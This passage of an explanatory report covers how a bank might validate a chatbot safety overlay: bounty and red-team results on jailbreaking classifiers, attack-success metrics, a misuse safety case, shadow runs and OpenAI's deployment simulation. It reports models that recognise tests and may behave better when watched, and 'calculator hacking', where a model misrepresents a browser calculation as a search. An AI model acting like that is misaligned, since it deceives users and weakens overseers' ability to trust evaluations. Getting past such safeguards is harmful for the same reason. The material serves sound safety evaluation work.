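After a change of base model, the validator needs to retest the whole system but can reuse the test messages, the policy and the labelling instructions. Scores for the overlay alone may carry over if it reads only text and the new model writes much like the old one. Even fine-tuning (further training of the same model) can change the results. Without the overlay, Llama 8B broke the rules 13 to 38 percentage points more often after Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on safety examples, because it had become worse at filling in the form. With the overlay and the handoff on, at most 0.3% of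 its answers broke the rules.

Claims about improvement carry over even less well. The layer that Areias and colleagues tested raised the estimated share of appropriate crisis replies from 28% to 88% with one base model and from 63% to 89% with another. These are gains of 59 and 26 points, though the estimates are imprecise. A supplier who advertised the 59-point gain would mislead most buyers, even though the claim was true.

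### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Outside testers rarely have a suitable test set ready. The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore ran in 2025, gives some idea of how they manage without one. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed language-model applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The pilot required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model.

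Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with selected users. Twelve served staff and five served customers or the public. The deployers chose which risks to test. They worried most about inaccurate answers, then about breaches of their industry's rules and about unsafe content.

The work at Changi Airport is the closest to a test of a safety layer. One firm attacked the airport's virtual concierge in six areas of content safety, while another simulated large numbers of realistic questions to find invented answers, toxic content and needless refusals. The measure for refusals was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. This is useful but is not a false positive rate, because it leaves out the harmless requests that the chatbot answered. The share can therefore be high even if the chatbot rarely refuses harmless requests.

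The testers found it hard to decide what to test and harder to find data. Few deployers had enough historical conversations, so testers often generated synthetic ones, which still took a lot of human work. They seldom used ready-made benchmarks except for content safety. Most used language models as graders but warned that people had to calibrate them. They also found that checking only the final answer made faults hard to trace.

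IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turned these lessons into voluntary guidelines. More than 60 companies commented on a draft that covered four risks, and the final version added biased decisions. The kit recommends testing the whole application's output first and then components such as input and output filters, particularly if the output is disappointing. Its tests for undesirable content also check whether the application is too cautious. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass thresholds. The pilot has continued in another form, possibly as an "assurance clinic", and the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that the first members of a new cohort have joined.

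The pilot is good evidence about how testers work, but it can't show how good their tests were. The organisers did not ask to see the results. Nobody compared the tested applications with similar untested ones, or checked whether they caused fewer problems afterwards. The deployers had volunteered, and some had picked their own testers. Participants called for accreditation and for standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result. Testing firms would profit from these, but the request is reasonable. IMDA could start by having two firms test the same application separately and comparing their findings.

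### What a pass allows the bank to do

Suppose the bank's overlay catches 470 of the 500 harmful exchanges and stays within both limits on false positives. The bank can claim that this version, with these settings, catches at least 91% of similar harmful exchanges, and it can proceed to replay and a shadow run. It can't yet estimate how much fraud would get through each month, because the validator chose the mix of cases. The score also doesn't account for people who change their approach after being blocked, or for base models that behave better than usual when they detect a test.

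A clear failure justifies a stronger conclusion. If the overlay misses a quarter of the plain cases that the bank's own fraud specialists wrote, the bank has little reason to expect it to do better against real fraudsters and should repair it before spending money on anything else.

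## Attacks by outside testers

To learn how people respond when the overlay blocks them, the deployer has to let skilled testers attack the system, a practice called red-teaming.

Red-teaming can give a very different impression from a test on a fixed set of cases. In early 2025, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against a Claude model. Adding classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a field.

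The 4.4% is an average over a fixed list of attacks. Real attackers drop attacks that fail and can reuse and share any that work, so one successful attack can matter more than thousands of failed ones.

### Measures of an attacker's effort

Repeated attempts can defeat a safety layer that stops almost all of them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The average success rate also doesn't show which requests are exposed. If half of all harmful requests got through 2% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 1%, but 400 attempts at each request would get answers to only about half of the requests. Attackers who learn from their failures will probably do better than these calculations predict.

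Published "attack success rates" are hard to interpret because the term has several meanings. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), it can mean the average over all attempts, the share of requests on which any attempt succeeds, or the share on which any variant of the attack succeeds. An overlay with a 1% chance of failure on each attempt would score 1% by the first definition and, after 400 attempts per request, 98% by the second. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that weaker variants of an attack can succeed on requests where the strongest one fails, so a developer who fixes only the reported weakness may leave others in place.

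The time a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards for the first time is easier to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak for both, as it had for every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown the improvement. Because the time to a first success also depends on luck and on how many people are trying, a validator should also report the number of serious successes per thousand attempts.

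The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on how much it unblocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that were probably harmless, from narrow ones, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class. At the bank, a jailbreak that produces one particular scam script is a fault to repair, while one that produces any script on demand would be a reason to stop the pilot.

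Attacks that get past the safety layer can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two known attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The grader therefore has to compare each answer with what the model would have written without the safety layer.

How useful an answer is to an attacker depends on what they could get elsewhere. In Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, a method gets the lowest rating if it takes attackers no further than their existing tools. The example given is tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would gain an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects it.

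Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. If a grader wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, 90 attempts against a perfect overlay have a 60% chance of producing at least one false success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that an attack's reported strength can depend substantially on the choice of grader. Serious successes are usually rare enough for a specialist to check every one.

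### Results for four Anthropic overlays

Cunningham and colleagues published unusually detailed results from a bounty programme. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

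| Overlay | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Hours to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 (0.0100–0.0320) | 27 on average for the four that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 (0.0011–0.0320) | 100 for the one that answered all eight |
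| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 (0.0029–0.0205) | 33 on average |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.0281) | 30 |

The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare, independent events. For a count of one, the lower limit is 0.025, the expected count at which one or more events would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 5.57, the expected count at which one or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 198 gives the rates per thousand queries in the last row.

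Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe design as the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. No two of the four rates differ significantly at the 5% level. If the first and last overlays were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities testers found in the two would be in the last. If testers had sent the last overlay three times as many queries and found three vulnerabilities, the difference would just have reached the 5% level.

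There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer designs, as a group, improve on the oldest. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in the three designs over 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 4.5% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence if the designs were grouped this way after the results were seen.

The campaigns also differed. For the last two designs, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking rubrics, and stopped charging usage credits for attempts. These changes probably made testing more efficient. The researchers also cut the rewards for less universal attacks, which may have discouraged participants from working on an attack that answered only six questions. The overlays protected different Claude models. If a single participant found several related vulnerabilities,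 the intervals would be too narrow.

The data on hours are no more conclusive. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe design and made one find, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000. That find took 30 hours, longer than the fastest find against any other design, but the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find even if both systems are equally hard to break.

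No bounty participant found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of the unguarded model under either of the last two designs. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results alone would have overstated that design's strength.

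### Why testers get different results

Similar amounts of effort can produce opposite results. Before the public challenge in 2025, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, for a reward of up to $15,000, and found no universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours competing for a top prize of $20,000, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

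The larger prize may have helped, but other things changed too. The prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical, which also made it harder to get around. (Anthropic checked the refusals of the later probe design in a shadow run.) The earlier participants had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

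Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can also create effective jailbreaks. Testers who attack only the classifiers will miss them.

Test results depend on the type of misuse tested at least as much as on who the testers are. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The bank can therefore learn almost nothing about fraud from a supplier's results on weapons. It also cannot count on a more capable base model for protection, since the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attack.

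### What a null result has to disclose

If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the rule of three still allows one success every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in less than a week. Even this bound applies only to attackers with the same skills and access as the testers, so the report should include:

- how many testers took part, what experience they had and how the deployer paid them;
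- the hours and attempts, with the rule for counting them;
- whether testers could automate their attacks, see scores, learn how the safeguards work and keep their accounts after repeated flags;
- the exact version they attacked, and any differences from the one that users will get;
- the definition of success, and evidence that the unguarded model can do the harmful task;
- any successes by other testers.

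The rate of successful attacks can change considerably depending on which chats are counted. In Anthropic's public challenge, 13,960 people took part in more than 800,000 chats. The figure of 339 covers only the people who got past at least one question, and they account for about 300,000 chats. One universal jailbreak is therefore about 0.001 per thousand chats if all chats are counted, and about 0.003 if only those 300,000 are.

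Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 discloses much of the information on the list. It reports that a bounty found no universal jailbreak, and it describes the bounty's limits. It also reports that British government testers had partial success within hours.

A validator can strengthen a null result by also giving the testers a version with a known weakness. If they miss the weakness, their failure to break the real version is little evidence that it is secure.

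To show with 95% confidence that the overlay meets the bank's threshold of at most 1 in 20 testers succeeding, the validator needs 59 untrained testers with no successes, or 93 with one success. The testers have to work separately, because their results wouldn't be independent if they shared a trick. The validator should also hire a few experts, since untrained customers can use a method once an expert publishes it.

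### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Seven hours of work might deter a prankster but not someone with months to spare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use the time an attack takes to estimate risk. Its hypothetical attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

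1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would ask.
2. Testers try to get the answers, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as the unguarded model's. This produces a curve for each tester, showing requests answered against time spent.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. Real bans would interrupt the test, so testers keep their accounts and get extra hours on their record instead. A second team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.
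4. The developer combines the curves and puts them into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds.

The model calculates expected annual harm, *R*, as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the harm from each successful attempt. *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The uplift is *R* with the assistant minus *R* without it.

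Safeguards enter the model as delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

so the attacker makes the same progress, only later.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Each needs 100 answers, after which they have a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage. Getting the answers from an unguarded assistant takes 20 days, and half of the people persist that long, so the expected damage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $5 million a year. An overlay that adds 60 days raises the time to 80 days. Only a tenth of the people persist that long, so the expected damage falls to $1 million. Without any assistant, 1% would persist long enough, and the expected damage would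 be $0.1 million. The overlay therefore cuts the harm added by the assistant from $4.9 million to $0.9 million a year, just within a limit of $1 million.

Testing continues after launch, and testers may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak that cuts the 60 days to almost nothing, the forecast returns to nearly $4.9 million. The developer then has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they tested it in a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely. The risk took three months to pass the limit because attempts take so long.

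### Weak points in the safety case

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but they say a developer can make every assumption conservative, so that any errors make the estimated risk too high.

Attackers' patience is difficult to estimate because the developer can learn about it only by asking experts. If 20% of the attackers in the example, rather than 10%, would persist for 80 days, the added harm would be $1.9 million and the developer would not launch. Clymer and colleagues accept that this is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. A reasonable compromise is to publish the estimate for a range of inputs and show which ones would reverse the decision.

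The number of attempts is also uncertain. It is fixed in the model, and in the simulation it doesn't change when a jailbreak is released. But a widely shared method would probably attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so the risk could pass the limit in less than three months. The developer can assume more attempts from the start, but would have to guess how many more.

The case also requires testers who are more competent, on average, than the attackers. This can be hard even when the attackers are novices, because novices can use what experts discover, and Anthropic's bounty participants missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found. Clymer and colleagues would address this by continuing the tests after launch and paying for jailbreaks that are already circulating. That should catch methods that are public or for sale, but it won't catch one that a small group keeps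 to itself. If the developer learns of a jailbreak two months late, the delay and a one-month repair together use up the whole three-month margin.

Another assumption is that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues judged that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need to reassess this for each model, especially as Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness of being tested in the model behind Fable 5.

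Finally, the method suits only slow harms. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle threats that develop too quickly for a repair. UK AISI expects developers to adapt the approach to their own risks, and the bank would have to change it a lot, because a fraudster needs only one good script and can use it the same afternoon. The bank would do better to keep its limit of 1 in 20 testers but respond in much less than a month. If anyone demonstrates a repeatable way to get scam scripts, the person on shift should switch the chatbot to fixed answers that day, and the bank should restore normal service only after the validator has retested the repair.

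## Shadow runs and replay on real traffic

The bank can estimate how often the overlay would interrupt ordinary customers by running it on messages those customers wrote. It can do this with shadow runs, in which the overlay evaluates live traffic without acting on it, or with replays of recorded conversations. Labelled tests and hired attackers can't provide this estimate, because someone other than the customers chose the messages.

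### Setting up a shadow run

In the simplest arrangement, the chatbot sends the overlay a copy of each exchange and carries on without waiting for a result. A crashed classifier then can't delay a customer, but the bank doesn't learn how much delay the overlay would add. To measure that, the bank can route messages through the overlay for the last few days of the shadow run, ignore its decisions, and abandon any check that takes longer than half a second.

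The shadow log should record the overlay's decision, where it would have cut off the reply and the fallback it would have sent, in addition to the scores, response times and versions that the bank already logs. It should also record whether the base model refused on its own, so that the validator can count those exchanges separately.

Staff who deal with customers should not see the safety layer's decisions during a shadow run. Hospitals often test AI this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a test in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the system's output. The evaluators reviewed anonymised results afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare a safety case. Hiding the output protected patients from an untested system and kept the system from influencing diagnoses.

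The bank needs one exception, for when a reviewer reads about a customer who is about to send their savings to a fraudster. The bank can't keep quiet in that case for the sake of the experiment, so the plan should name the person reviewers must tell.

There is no standard design for the bank to copy. Hospitals call shadow runs silent trials, and a review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge variation in their methods and measures, and no clear guidelines. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also concludes that the methods are not yet standardised.

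### A silent trial in Toronto

In one of these trials, a good test result proved badly misleading. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis (kidney swelling that occurs when urine drains poorly) would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original data.

From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients at a Toronto hospital. The clinicians treated the infants as usual without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, so it had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

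The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They had first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and differed in which kidney was affected, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. After finding the format problem, they retrained the model on both sets of images and tested it on a second group of new patients, where it reached 0.91.

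The repair helped less with false alarms. Specificity was 69% in the original test, about 30% in the first silent group after the change of format, and just over 50% in the second. The retrained model still flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. A validator who looked only at the AUROC would have missed this, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

A safety overlay could fail simply because live exchanges arrive without line breaks or with the system prompt attached. The bank would notice within minutes if the overlay flagged every exchange, but it would probably not notice that the overlay never received the ends of long replies unless someone compared the logged text with what customers saw. The validator can also send some labelled harmful exchanges through the shadow system. If the overlay catches fewer of them than it did in the offline test, the connection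 is probably faulty.

The hospital could later check which infants had surgery, but a chat rarely has such a clear outcome, so the bank has to rely on reviewers.

### What the reviewers read

Suppose the overlay flags 590 of the bank's 200,000 chats in a month. Reviewers can read all 590, along with perhaps 2,000 unflagged chats, most of which scored just below the cut-off. The validator then reweights the sample to correct for the uneven selection.

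Reviewers should receive the flagged and unflagged chats in one shuffled queue, without the overlay's scores or decisions. Reviewers who know the overlay flagged a chat may look harder for something wrong with it. A mixed queue also contains a higher share of harmful chats than a queue of only unflagged ones, which should help reviewers stay alert.

If the reviewers judge 500 of the flags to be wrong, the false positive rate is 0.25%, with a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.27%. The whole interval is below the bank's limit of 0.3%. In the labelled test, with only 5,000 ordinary exchanges, the interval for a similar rate would be about 0.12% to 0.42%. Repeat customers make both intervals somewhat too narrow, but the shadow run's estimate is still much more precise.

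The shadow run is less useful for rare groups. Only about 200 customers would report a scam during the month. If the overlay flagged four of them, the rate would be 2%, with an interval of 0.5% to 5%. The 500 scam reports in the labelled test are better evidence of how often the overlay flags such customers, and the labelled harmful exchanges are better evidence of its sensitivity.

### How long it should last

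Software faults often appear early in a shadow run. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a program that checked the output of an AI agent. On the first day, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The researchers corrected the rule the same day, reran their offline tests and only then started counting. The checker flagged nothing in the next 26 days.

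Leaving the first day out of the count was right, and any change to the bank's overlay should also restart the count. But a checker that never flags anything may have had nothing to catch, or it may be missing every problem. The evidence that this one worked came from the offline tests, where it stopped all six bad cases.

Changes in traffic take longer to appear. The bank's customers probably ask different questions at weekends and on payday, so the run should last at least four full weeks and include the end of a month. The validator should report each week separately. With an average of about 150 flags a week, the weekly count would usually fall between 125 and 175 if only chance were involved. If one week has 220, the bank should find out what changed before it relies on the monthly average.

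Even a long run may not cover a full year. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently for six months, over 1,052 hospital admissions, with results reported month by month. Few companies would delay a safety overlay that long. The bank deletes stored text after 90 days, so it can't instead replay chats from last Christmas or the last tax deadline. It could make such replays possible in future by keeping a small sample from each month with the personal details removed. It could also continue the shadow run during the pilot for customers who aren't in it.

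### Anthropic's shadow run in December 2025

Cunningham and colleagues ran their overlay, a probe followed by a second classifier, in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the overlay flagged 0.05% of queries, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges were not flagged.

The overlay used about an eighth as much computation as the earlier design, which combined a small and a larger classifier, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that read every exchange. The probe accounted for only part of this saving, because an updated second classifier had already cut computation to a third. According to Anthropic, the new overlay would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the company's first version.

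These savings depend on how much traffic the probe escalates, which is hard to estimate from a test set. Doubling that share would double the cost of the second stage. The share may also have been unusually low in December. Many universities close for part of the month, so there may have been fewer of the innocent chemistry and biology questions that a weapons classifier is most likely to flag.

The 0.05% is a flag rate because it counts every query that the overlay would have refused, harmful or not. In a million queries, that is 500 flags. If all 500 were mistakes, the false positive rate would be 0.05%, and if 400 were real attempts to get help with weapons, it would be 0.01%. Someone would have to read the flagged queries to find the actual rate, and Cunningham and colleagues report no such review. Their result still shows that few innocent users would have noticed the overlay.

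Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from its original system. The earlier figure, 0.38%, comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and measures something else.

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers | All queries that the overlay flagged |
| Traffic | 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users | One month of live traffic |
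| Subject of the rules | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Base model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

An increase in refusals leaves out exchanges that the base model would have refused anyway, while a flag rate includes them. The earlier figure is also imprecise, since 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. The rate also depends on the rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a broader set of weapons, it was about 1.74%, more than four times as high.

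Cunningham and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. The probe design refused 0.050%, which is about a third lower, not 87% lower. Two other designs they tried refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, though the probe design took the least compute to run. The comparison is still imperfect because the four rates come from different periods and partly from different base models.

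### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A shadow run needs a finished system and several weeks. Replay can provide an estimate sooner. The most thorough study of it is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers work at OpenAI and wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. Their method has five steps:

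1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have model graders label the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

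The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about tool use. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but studied the earlier releases in retrospect.

They first used the simulation to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers only forbidden content. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in every case the test got right, plus five more. If the two methods were equally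 good, a result that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the test's six errors concerned extremism, where its measured failure rate was always zero, so it could not show a change.

The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, and it beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

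The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 11 would have given a smaller error, a factor of about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

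The researchers also corrected two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the paper shows the results with and without them. Correcting mistakes openly is good practice, but because these changes came after the outcomes were known, the final comparison with the existing test no longer counts as a preregistered result.

For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings. A single week of recorded traffic is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. The study also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People with something to hide may well prefer some of those routes. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than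 about one in 200,000 messages, so testers still need to attack the system to check for rare, severe harms.

### Models can recognise tests

Another advantage of replay over written tests is that the model is less likely to recognize it as a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The format often made the tests recognizable, for example when a question read like an exam.

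A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave normally during it. But in tests for deception and cheating, the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Monitors judged that this awareness affected its decisions more often in those tests than in the simulation.

For a safety overlay, the base model's ability to detect a test matters mostly when the validator tests the whole system. If the base model behaves unusually well because it detects the test, the overlay has fewer harmful replies to catch, and the system looks safer than it is. Running the overlay alone on finished exchanges avoids this problem because the base model writes nothing new.

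### Public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

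*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, which are mostly absent from WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

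Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. All these forecasts were for OpenAI's models, and nobody has checked whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models.

The bank's validator could use WildChat to check, with little effort, whether the overlay flags ordinary conversation. WildChat contains too little about payments and scams to replace the bank's own logs, so the contract should guarantee the validator access to them.

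### Adapting replay to an overlay

OpenAI replays conversations to see what a new model would write. If the bank is adding an overlay to a model it already uses, the replies already exist, so the validator can feed the recorded exchanges to the overlay. This takes little compute and lets the validator compare several versions or cut-offs on the same chats. The validator needs new replies only if the bank also changes the base model, or if the overlay sends bad answers back to the model for repair.

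To forecast how many customers the overlay would interrupt, the validator should count only the first flag in each conversation, because the overlay would have stopped the conversation at that point.

A chatbot that can make payments needs extra care, because a replay must not move real money. OpenAI handled a similar problem in coding tasks by having another language model imitate the tools. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The bank could use a copy of its payment system filled with invented accounts.

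The validator should record the flag rate and false positive rate predicted from the replay, then compare them with the shadow run. Suppose the predicted flag rate is 0.3% and the shadow run's is 0.6%. To find the cause, the validator can replay the exchanges from the shadow run. If the overlay makes the same decisions, the replay software is working, and the traffic has probably changed since the bank recorded the older chats. If the decisions differ, the replay and shadow systems are not identical, and the engineers should look for a difference like the image format in Toronto.

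### Reactions that neither method records

Customers never see the overlay act in a shadow run or a replay, so neither test shows whether they would rephrase a blocked question, give up, phone the bank or look for a way round the block. A fraudster whose request the overlay flags in shadow still gets the script and has no reason to try again. In live use, some would try again, which would raise the flag rate, and some would succeed. If the overlay flagged 90 harmful exchanges in the shadow month, but a third of those people would have got what they wanted on a later attempt, it would have prevented only 60 of the 90 in live use. The log also doesn't show whether a scam victim would have called the number in the fallback message. The bank can learn these things only by letting the overlay act on real customers.

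## Pilot deployment with real users

In a pilot, the overlay blocks real customers for the first time, and a scam victim who doesn't get help in time may lose money. Staff also have to deal with flags while customers wait, which they didn't have to do in the shadow run.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to a refusal, based on interviews with six people who used chatbots for mental-health support and ten mental-health professionals. One user later decided that the chatbot had been right to stop him. Another understood the refusal but still felt that nobody could help, and a third switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. Six users are too few to show how common each reaction is, but the third case matters to the bank because a blocked fraudster could also get the script from another chatbot, and the bank's log would still show a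 success. The log also doesn't distinguish a blocked scam victim who gives up from one who phones the fraud line. To tell such cases apart, the bank has to link blocked chats to its phone and fraud records.

Staff can also make a safety tool less effective by not following its advice or not using it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that checked clinicians' notes at 16 Kenyan clinics and raised a red alert if it detected a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice in 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of the cases and not at all in 23.2%. With an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision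 Support for Primary Care* (2025).

In a pilot with a tenth of the customers, the bank's reviewers would need about seven hours a month to check the 70 or so flags. They should get only those seven hours, or the pilot won't show whether they could handle the 690 flags a month expected from all customers.

### Choosing who gets the overlay first

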